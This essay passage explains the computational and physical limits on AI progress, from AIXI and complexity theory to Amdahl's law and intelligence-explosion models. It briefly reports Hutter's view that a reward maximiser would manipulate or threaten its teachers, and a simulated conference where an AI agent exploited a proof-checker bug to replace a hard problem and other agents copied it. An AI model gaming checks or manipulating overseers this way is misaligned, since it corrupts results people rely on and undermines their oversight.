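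A high bound is much less useful than a low one, because it leaves open how close a real machine can get to it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but does not explain how to build a modern one. They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI, but they see a resemblance between Solomonoff induction and the training of large language models, which also learn to predict sequences from a vast range of sources.

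Alignment researchers ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. If they can answer, as Shannon could for chess, they still have to find a method that needs less computing power. If they can't, a faster computer would not help, because nobody knows what to run on it. AIXI is such a solution for prediction and planning, but not for choosing goals. Hutter thinks a pure reward maximiser such as AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. Its designers would have to prevent this however much computing power they had.

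A solution that assumes unlimited computing power may also leave out a large part of what makes reasoning hard. AIXI, for example, never has to decide which of two calculations is worth doing, a choice every real reasoner makes constantly.

### Wiedermann's argument about superintelligence

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann has used the theory of computability to argue against superintelligence, by which he means the ability to solve problems that human minds could not solve even in principle. *Algorithmic iteration for computational intelligence* describes arguments of this type as more technically challenging than those that appeal to consciousness. Wiedermann's argument has four steps:

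1. A mind differs from a classical Turing machine because it interacts with its surroundings, changes over time and has no fixed stopping point. Information from outside could in principle let it solve problems that no Turing machine can.
2. The problems that a human-level mind can solve all lie within Σ₂, the class of questions of the form "is there a number m such that for every n…?". Wiedermann offers this as a thesis, not a theorem. He relies partly on the physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that mathematicians might be able to decide such questions.
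3. Some problems within this class become harder faster than any program can calculate. An example is the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. With five states it can run for 47,176,870 steps, and with six for more than 10²⁸⁷⁹.
4. No exponential growth in computing power, or any other growth that a program could calculate, can keep up with such a problem. Artificial minds will therefore face the same limits as human ones.

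Wiedermann accepts that machines may solve the problems within human reach much faster and more reliably than people do.

The last step of the argument is sound for every finite speed, and Walsh likewise says that no growth in performance can make an undecidable problem decidable. An accelerated machine would escape this limit by completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Only finitely many Turing machines have a given number of states, so Copeland's combined device could find out which of them halt, run those to the end and report the longest run.

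The step about human minds is much weaker. Nobody has shown that people can decide every question in Σ₂, and a person with finite memory and a finite life will deal with only finitely many cases. A machine could be far more capable than any person while both remained far below Wiedermann's limit. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually every task, and such a system would not need to solve any uncomputable problem.

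Walsh adds that results about computational difficulty mostly concern the worst case, whereas AI programs often find good solutions with rules of thumb. Genewein and colleagues think that general limits of this kind rarely show whether a superintelligent system could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing.

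## How much a large but finite gain in speed buys

A real computer will only ever complete finitely many steps, so a forecaster has to ask how many more steps future computers will take and what those steps will achieve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion (10¹⁰). In principle, each of today's AI systems could then run in more copies than there are people on Earth.

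### Where the factor of ten billion comes from

The estimate combines the three yearly rates given earlier. The hardware rate (1.5) has held for about six decades and the investment rate (2.5) for about one. The algorithm rate (3) measures how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls. For example, the computing needed to match the 2012 score of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has fallen about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that the rate for modern models is closer to six.

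Epoch AI's figures for yearly growth from hardware and investment together are lower than Genewein and colleagues' 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times. They are 3.3 times for the record data centre and 2.5 times for the capacity added worldwide. Such differences become very large over ten years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' three rates, rounded down | 10 | 10¹⁰ |
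| The same, with Ho and colleagues' rate for algorithms and no rounding | 22.5 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Epoch AI's rate for added capacity, with a rate of 3 for algorithms | 7.5 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| No growth in investment | 4.5 | 3 × 10⁶ |

### What the factor does to the largest solvable problem

The benefit of extra speed depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a problem of size n takes f(n) steps, and the largest problem a computer can solve in the time available has size N. A computer 10¹⁰ times faster can solve problems up to size M, where f(M) = 10¹⁰ × f(N). If the work grows as n², then M² = 10¹⁰ × N², so M is 10⁵ times N. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, then 2ᴹ = 10¹⁰ × 2ᴺ, so M is only about 33 more than N, because 10¹⁰ is roughly 2³³.

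| Work grows as | Example | Gain in the largest solvable size | New limit if the old one was 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Running the same program on n separate files | 10¹⁰ times | 10¹² |
| n² | Comparing every pair of n items | 10⁵ times | 10 million |
| n³ | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places by the standard method | About 2,150 times | About 215,000 |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | 33 more | 133 |

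If computing speed grows tenfold a year, exhaustive search can handle only about 3.3 more yes-or-no choices each year. Going from 100 choices to 200 takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, times as many steps, which requires about thirty years of growth at that rate. That factor is larger than the gap in speed between all of today's electronic computers combined and Lloyd's exploding one-kilogram computer. Cryptographers rely on this arithmetic. If an attacker can do no better than try every key, adding 34 bits to the key cancels a ten-billion-fold gain in speed.

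Even these gains may be overestimates outside AI, because the factor of 10¹⁰ includes better algorithms for training AI models, which don't help with an unrelated search problem. Hardware and investment alone would give a factor of about 550,000 in a decade, which adds 19 choices. This gain is also in total computing power, so a task gets the full benefit only if many processors can share the work. Exhaustive search is easy to share, since each processor can test different combinations.

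### P versus NP and the worst case

Many practical problems seem to belong in the bottom row of the table, but nobody has proved that they do. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in almost no time by looking up 44,850 pairs. It could search for such a group by trying every set of 300 users, but there are far too many, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

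A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same. Tens of thousands of problems, called NP-complete, are equivalent in that a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all. They include the search for groups of friends and the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

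P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. AI had just settled an easier related problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November that VP and VNP are different. These classes are counterparts of P and NP for calculations made up of additions and multiplications, and theorists had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

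A proof that P and NP differ would mean that every algorithm for an NP-complete problem is slow on its worst-case inputs, though it might be quick on almost all the inputs that anyone cares about. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL describe this pattern for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. Programs often solve practical instances very efficiently, but some of these instances still take exponential time.

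### A better algorithm against a faster computer

In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that each offer up to three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". At least one alternative in every condition must hold. Exhaustive search tries up to 2ⁿ combinations of values for n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster algorithm that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It takes about φⁿ steps, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The table leaves out a factor for the length of the formula.

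| Variables | Steps for exhaustive search | Steps for the 1985 algorithm | Gain from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 40,000 times |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 billion times |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁴¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ times |

At 10²¹ steps per second, the earlier estimate for all the world's computers, exhaustive search on 100 variables takes about 40 years, while the 1985 algorithm takes less than a second. From about 109 variables on, switching from exhaustive search to the algorithm saves more time than switching to a computer ten billion times faster, and the algorithm's advantage grows with the number of variables. But its running time is still exponential, so the faster computer would let it handle only 48 more variables in the same time.

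### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Exhaustive search takes about 2^n steps, and the 1985 algorithm about 2^(0.69n). If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms might lower the coefficient of n further, but not below c.

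OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, each with an algorithm that an AI model had found. Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that is a power of the formula's length, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O stands for an unstated constant. Since log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simpler proofs soon followed. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes an 18-page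 one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The refutation has no direct practical use, because the speedup begins only at enormous input sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's settings that the fastest version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer's memory could hold such an input. Practical SAT programs instead derive a new condition from each dead end and use it to avoid similar ones. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs.

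It also doesn't make most other NP-complete problems faster to solve. Fortnow notes that the best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. A computer could translate that problem into 3-SAT, but the translation creates too many variables. If it turned n cities into n² variables, for example, even an algorithm that took far fewer than 2^(n²) steps could take more than 2ⁿ.

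The damage to theory is greater. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many known algorithms were close to the best possible. Those arguments no longer work, though their conclusions may still be true. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that two other conjectures failed in the same month. One concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Theorists believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent in n² even slightly, until Anthropic produced one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the work, if the constant factors are equal.

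A forecaster who relies on a hardness result should check whether it has been proved unconditionally or depends on a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, the practical limit may barely change.

### Problems that provably need exponential time

Some problems need exponential time regardless of whether P equals NP. One is a time-limited version of the halting problem, which asks whether program p, given its own text as input, halts within T steps. A computer can always find out by running p for T steps, but the work grows exponentially with the number of digits in T. A T with 31 digits is at least 10³⁰.

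A variant of the halting proof shows that no cleverer method can avoid this. Suppose a program F could always answer within √T steps. We could then build a program q that takes any program p, runs F on it with T set to 10 to the power of the length of p's text, and does the opposite of what F predicts. When q runs on its own text, a "yes" from F makes it loop forever, and a "no" makes it halt soon after √T steps, well within the deadline, so F is wrong either way. √T also grows exponentially with the number of digits in T, so any correct program must sometimes take exponential time.

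Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that an algorithm also needs exponential time to work out who wins from any given chess position on an n × n board. J. M. Robson soon proved the same for draughts. These theorems don't apply to ordinary boards, which have a fixed size. In ordinary chess, computers beat every human player without having worked out who wins with perfect play.

### The argument from diminishing returns

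Even where computers succeed, progress may be slow relative to the computing power they use. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued this in early 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He estimated that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, doubling every 18 months, and he thought the effects on society had been gradual. Genewein and colleagues project growth by the same factor in a single decade.

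His main example was chess. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so a lead of 100 points gives 64%. The ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. A rough calculation suggests why. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that searches every continuation needs about 35 times as many steps to look one move further ahead. With 10¹⁰ times as many steps, it could look six or seven moves further.

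Felten then supposed that designing better AI is like chess, so that a machine's performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I, then over time T it grows roughly as T log T. Between T = 100 and T = 200, it would grow by a factor of only 2.3. He admitted that nobody knows whether AI design is like this, but found it very plausible. The result also depends on how one measures skill, since a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

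The writer Ramez Naam drew a similar conclusion from computational chemistry, which remains hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. With the fastest methods he considered, the number of steps grows as the square of the problem's size. Suppose the work of designing a mind of intelligence n also grows as n², and a human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. With twice the team's capacity for work, that AI can design a successor of intelligence √2, or about 70% of its own. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the more general caution that growth whose rate keeps rising is a strong assumption.

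### Gwern's replies

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind such arguments and disputes every step. The reasoning is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can. Solving these would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would have small consequences in the long run.

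Like Walsh, Gwern points out that results about hard classes concern the worst case, whereas real tasks seldom require an exact answer on every input. The best guarantee for the travelling salesman problem with n locations is roughly 2ⁿ steps. For 85,900 locations that number has nearly 26,000 digits, yet Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest tour through a set of that size. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. People can also change the task, for instance by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots can always determine their position. Fortnow similarly finds few real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that we would still need P to equal NP to solve.

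Approximation also has limits. Gasarch notes that the Unique Games Conjecture has now been proved. It implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee good approximations to certain problems. One such problem is to choose the fewest people in a network so that every friendship includes at least one of them. A fast algorithm can always find a group at most twice as large as necessary, but none can guarantee a fixed ratio below two. This limit again concerns the worst case, so it restricts what a machine can guarantee more than what it will usually achieve.

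Gwern also objects that a hard problem can be harder for some agents than for others. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, and two agents facing the same exponential growth may differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. Naam's calculation includes no extra hardware for the AI, although a capable system could probably obtain more. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers, so machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours to outdo us.

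The last reply is that small advantages can have large effects. For example, a player who wins 64% of games, with no draws, wins a match of 101 games more than 99% of the time. If rivals compete repeatedly for the same markets or votes, a modest lead in each contest may be decisive. This reply is much weaker where there is no opponent. A model that is slightly better than its rivals at designing drugs may still fail to find one that works.

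Together, these replies refute the claim that complexity theory prevents AI from having large effects. They don't show that returns to computing power are high. Those returns depend on the task, and estimating them requires evidence about AI systems themselves.

### How AI performance has risen with computing power

The best-known evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the prediction error of language models was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Doubling C reduced the error by about 3%. If the formula held over a factor of 10¹⁰, the error would fall to about a third of its starting value (10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.32). The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that the error approaches zero, and no model can predict text perfectly.

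However, prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, and a small improvement in it may accompany a new ability. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws are highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. They leave open whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or only with its logarithm. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, progress would be exponential in the first case and linear in the second. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which they cite, found performance accelerating on many tests. It also found models approaching the maximum score on many of them, and a test on which every model scores close to 100% can measure little further improvement. Ho and colleagues therefore combine results from many tests into a common scale.

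Developers can also spend more computing when a model answers. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing spent, both in training and in answering. Models can also make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

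1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give 99%. This works only if the attempts are independent and there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Mathematics suits this approach well because Lean can check proofs automatically. If a model lacks an idea that the problem requires, its chance of success on each attempt may be zero, in which case more attempts won't help.

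The surest benefit of more computing power is that work AI can already do becomes cheaper to repeat. This is the top row of the table of problem sizes, where the gain is largest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, prices for reaching fixed test scores have fallen even faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year, partly because suppliers compete.

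Cheaper computing may not lower bills. More capable models might need far more computing, and in areas such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders would both have reason to buy as much as they could.

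## Work that faster computing cannot hurry

Cheaper and faster computing helps only with the part of a job that is computing. If every calculation finished the moment it began, engineers would still have to decide what to calculate, and doctors would still have to wait to see whether their patients recovered. This remaining work limits the gain from any computer, even an accelerated Turing machine.

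### Amdahl's law

Suppose a ten-day job consists of one day waiting for a delivery, then nine days of computing. A computer ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 days, which makes the job 5.3 times faster. A computer a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.09 days, or 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave the day of waiting, so the job can never go more than ten times faster.

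In general, if a computer does a fraction p of a job N times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, as a case against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions in the programs of the day were "housekeeping", which moved data around and seemed to allow no parallel work. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup to a factor of five to seven. An accelerated machine would escape this version of the problem, because it speeds up steps that must run one after another, but it would not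 shorten the wait for events outside the machine, such as a delivery.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. The agents correspond to processors and divide the routine subtasks among themselves, while the unfamiliar parts of the job wait for a person's judgement. Adding agents does not speed up those parts, but more agents can handle more routine problems in the same time. This point, known as Gustafson's law, is the usual reply to Amdahl's law.

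Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck of this kind at the company. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, because the AI model Claude wrote most of it, and human reviewers couldn't keep up. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes too, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The fraction of work that computers can't speed up may therefore shrink once people identify the bottleneck.

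### A ceiling on research with unlimited computing

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, all of them required. Research is more flexible, since a laboratory with free computing might run more simulations and fewer physical tests. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the better a surplus in one task makes up for a shortage in another.

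Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research around this number. L is the number of human researchers, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If σ lies between 0 and 1 and AI has unlimited computing for its share, research capacity can rise no higher than

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Research capacity is measured in researchers, so a capacity of 100L means as much research as a workforce 100 times as large would do without AI. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, 1 − α is 0.1 and the ceiling on capacity is 100L. If AI can do 99% of them, the ceiling is 10,000L.

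The case of σ = 0.5 is easy to check by hand because the model's formula then reduces to 1/R = the average of 1/r over all tasks, where R is research capacity and r is the effort that goes into each task.

1. At first, 1,000 people cover all the tasks evenly. Count this level of effort as r = 1,000 for every task, so R is 1,000.
2. AI takes over nine tenths of the tasks and puts unlimited effort into them. For those tasks 1/r is zero.
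3. All 1,000 people move to the remaining tenth. Each of those tasks now gets ten times the effort, so r is 10,000.
4. The average of 1/r is 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1/100,000, so R is 100,000.

Capacity has risen a hundredfold, with one factor of ten from concentrating people on fewer tasks and the other from the surplus in the automated tasks. If σ is 0, the surplus adds nothing and the ceiling falls to L/(1 − α), the same limit as in Amdahl's law.

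With finite computing, capacity may be much lower than the ceiling. It can't exceed the number of people plus the number of researchers the AI is equivalent to. In the example, 1,000 people and AI equivalent to 50,000 researchers would have a capacity of at most 51,000.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same structure to the whole economy and call the scarce tasks "weak links". If an economy had unlimited output in every task but one, its total output would still be no greater than the output of that one task. They also estimate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 while their machines kept improving at the historical rate. The figure is rough, since they dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". If it is even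 roughly right, raising α has contributed far more to productivity growth than making machines better at work they already did.

### What is known about σ

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ.

| σ | Ceiling if AI can do 90% of tasks | Ceiling if AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10L | 100L |
| 0.17 | 16L | 260L |
| 0.5 | 100L | 10,000L |
| 0.61 | 370L | 130,000L |
| 0.67 | 1,100L | 1.1 million L |
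| 0.83 | 760,000L | 580 billion L |

There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Models of AI and economic growth have used values of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, based on data about how machines replace labour across the economy. Tadepalli uses 0.61 and allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. Across that range, the ceiling for 90% automation varies by a factor of more than 70,000, so forecasters can use the formula to show that a ceiling exists but not to predict how high it is.

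The ceiling also rises as AI takes on longer tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can manage doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The estimate is based on how long people need for a set of test tasks. With σ = 0.5, each doubling raises the ceiling about sixfold. But the estimate relies on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, and Tadepalli's other fits give shares from 30% to 73%.

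The model leaves out the computing that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and computing can replace each other in AI research, and got two incompatible answers. They found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all the computing used for research, which means that the two replace each other easily. The elasticity was about zero when they considered only experiments on the scale of the largest models, which means that extra researchers could hardly make up for a shortage of computing.

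Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the opposite case to Tadepalli's, with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. If thinking and computing have equal weight, progress can become at most twice as fast when σ is 0.5 and 32 times as fast when it is 0.83. Forethought considers any limit below tenfold implausible, because so many clever researchers could get more out of the same chips, for example by stopping unpromising experiments early. Better algorithms would also let those chips run more experiments.

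According to Forethought, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing, so the world can now run fewer experiments close to that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved any more slowly. This is good evidence against a hard limit so far, even if, as a sceptic can argue, only experiments close to that size count. It can't rule out a limit that appears at much higher speeds.

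The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI researchers often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. Unlimited computing speed would remove this bottleneck because most of the wait is computing, which is not the case in biology or engineering.

### DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, sort the limits on a superintelligent system into six kinds. The last column of the table describes how an accelerated machine would affect each one.

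| Limit | What it covers | Would unlimited computing speed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy that computing needs, the information that fits into a given space | Only for the computer itself, which would have to break these limits to exist |
| Real time | Experiments on things that nobody can simulate accurately enough | No |
| Physical manipulation | The time, energy and materials needed to build things | No |
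| Ignorance | Missing knowledge, imprecise measurements, limited control | No |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many steps | Yes |
| Logic | The halting problem and statements that a given system of axioms can't settle | In part, since some questions are beyond accelerated machines too |

A faster computer may suggest a new drug within seconds, but it doesn't speed up the chemical reactions in a patient's body. Anthropic observes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. It also notes that a constitution fixes when elections take place and that two strangers don't become old friends in a weekend.

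Progress in computing itself depends on manufacturing. A better chip design has no effect until a factory produces the chip, and the factory may first need new equipment and more electricity. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect manufacturing to slow any cycle in which AI designs the hardware for its successors. Some arrangements of matter that a designer can describe may also be impossible to produce with finite space and energy.

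Computing can sometimes make up for missing data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will run out of new high-quality text later this decade. One way around such a shortage is for a system to generate its own data, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. The rules of a game determine who has won, so every game provides reliable new information. But language models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered text stop improving and may get worse.

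Facts about the physical world ultimately have to come from observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on text limited to what scientists knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment, but the problem doesn't depend on the model's design. Even the ideal agent AIXI has to wait for observations to find out which environment it is in.

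Genewein and colleagues warn that their list rarely settles whether a particular feat is possible, such as simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate and wildlife. Limits on exact solutions do not determine how good an approximation might be, and sometimes the only way to find out is to look for one. The limits on physical work are similarly inconclusive, because we know that a medical experiment takes time but not how many experiments a cure for ageing would require.

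### Forecasts of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. A forecaster who measures those conditions with a slight error will eventually get the forecast badly wrong, even with a perfect model and an infinitely fast computer. We can calculate how much a more accurate measurement would improve the forecast.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, sets out the standard formula. Let ε be the error in the first measurement. After a time t, the error in the forecast is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when this error reaches some tolerance δ. Solving Cεe^(λT) = δ for the time T gives

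T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε))

The forecast length T depends on the logarithm of the measurement error ε, so making the measurement a million times more precise adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to the forecast, however long it already was. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day and the gain is about 40 days. Another 40 days would take a further millionfold improvement, so the instruments would have to be a trillion times more precise than at the start.

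Faster computing can reduce rounding errors and allow a more detailed model, but it can't supply digits that nobody measured. The formula applies only to predictions of the system's exact state. A forecaster may still predict averages, such as the difference between summer and winter temperatures, far beyond T. Someone who can keep measuring and correcting may not need a long forecast. A pilot, for example, can keep a plane level without knowing next month's gusts.

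### Ways to shorten the wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that experiments and equipment would slow research by AI, but they still expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold, which leaves ample room for delays.

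They also suggest several ways to reduce the delays. If experiments are scarce and thinking is plentiful, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the most useful experiments. AI researchers could go back over old data, and in fields such as materials science they could often replace physical tests with simulations. People, and later robots, could run many more trials in parallel.

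A simulation can't reveal an effect that depends on something its makers didn't know about. Running a thousand five-year trials side by side produces more results, but it still takes five years. If each trial has to build on the result of the last, ten rounds take fifty years. Extra thinking probably helps most by improving the planning, which can reduce the number of rounds.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a more pessimistic assumption, that the more researchers there are, the less of the remaining work they can do in parallel. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of their number. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before they allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. On this assumption, they concede, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The forecast therefore depends more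 on how much of the work must be done in sequence than on the number of AI researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up a century's worth of progress. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's view that the scarcest task limits everything else, because advances in separate fields can add up even though a single product, such as a new medicine, needs every one of its stages. So even if a forecast of total progress is right, a forecast for a particular product based on it can be wrong.

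Tadepalli's ceiling rises without limit as α approaches 1, and full automation would remove it because no work would have to wait for people. Tadepalli assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and says that the case where none do needs a different model. But even full automation would not remove the wait for cells to grow, because α covers only tasks that somebody performs. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that even fully digital researchers, thinking at superhuman speed, would have to wait for the results of their experiments.

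### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Almost nothing in mathematics has to wait for the physical world. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow, with a suitable outside force, can produce infinite values in finite time. OpenAI also released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer could check.

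Some AI research is nearly as free of outside delays. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

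Even in these fields, fast work is only as reliable as the checks on it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick.

AI has also helped medicine in the stages that consist of computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to determine the protein structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. In 2026 researchers described a system whose agents propose new uses for existing drugs and rank the proposals in tournaments. The top-ranked proposal is still a hypothesis, and testing it in patients takes time.

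Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four to find the molecule and six to test it on people. If computing reduced the first stage to nothing, development would still take six years, making it only about 1.7 times faster. To do better, the developers would have to shorten the trials, for example by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts who will recover. AI might well help find such a sign, but somebody would have to follow patients long enough to confirm that it works before relying on it.

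Some of the delay comes from procedure rather than biology. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government could shorten that notice without new technology.

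## Growth models in which AI progress becomes infinite at a finite date

AI software research has few of the outside delays that slow medical research, and AI already does part of the work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers turned this idea into equations, and in some of these AI goes through infinitely many doublings before a fixed date, just as an accelerated Turing machine completes infinitely many steps within one second.

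### The doubling argument

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers that run on those computers take over the work of improving them. After two years, the computers are twice as fast and the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point the computers are infinitely fast.

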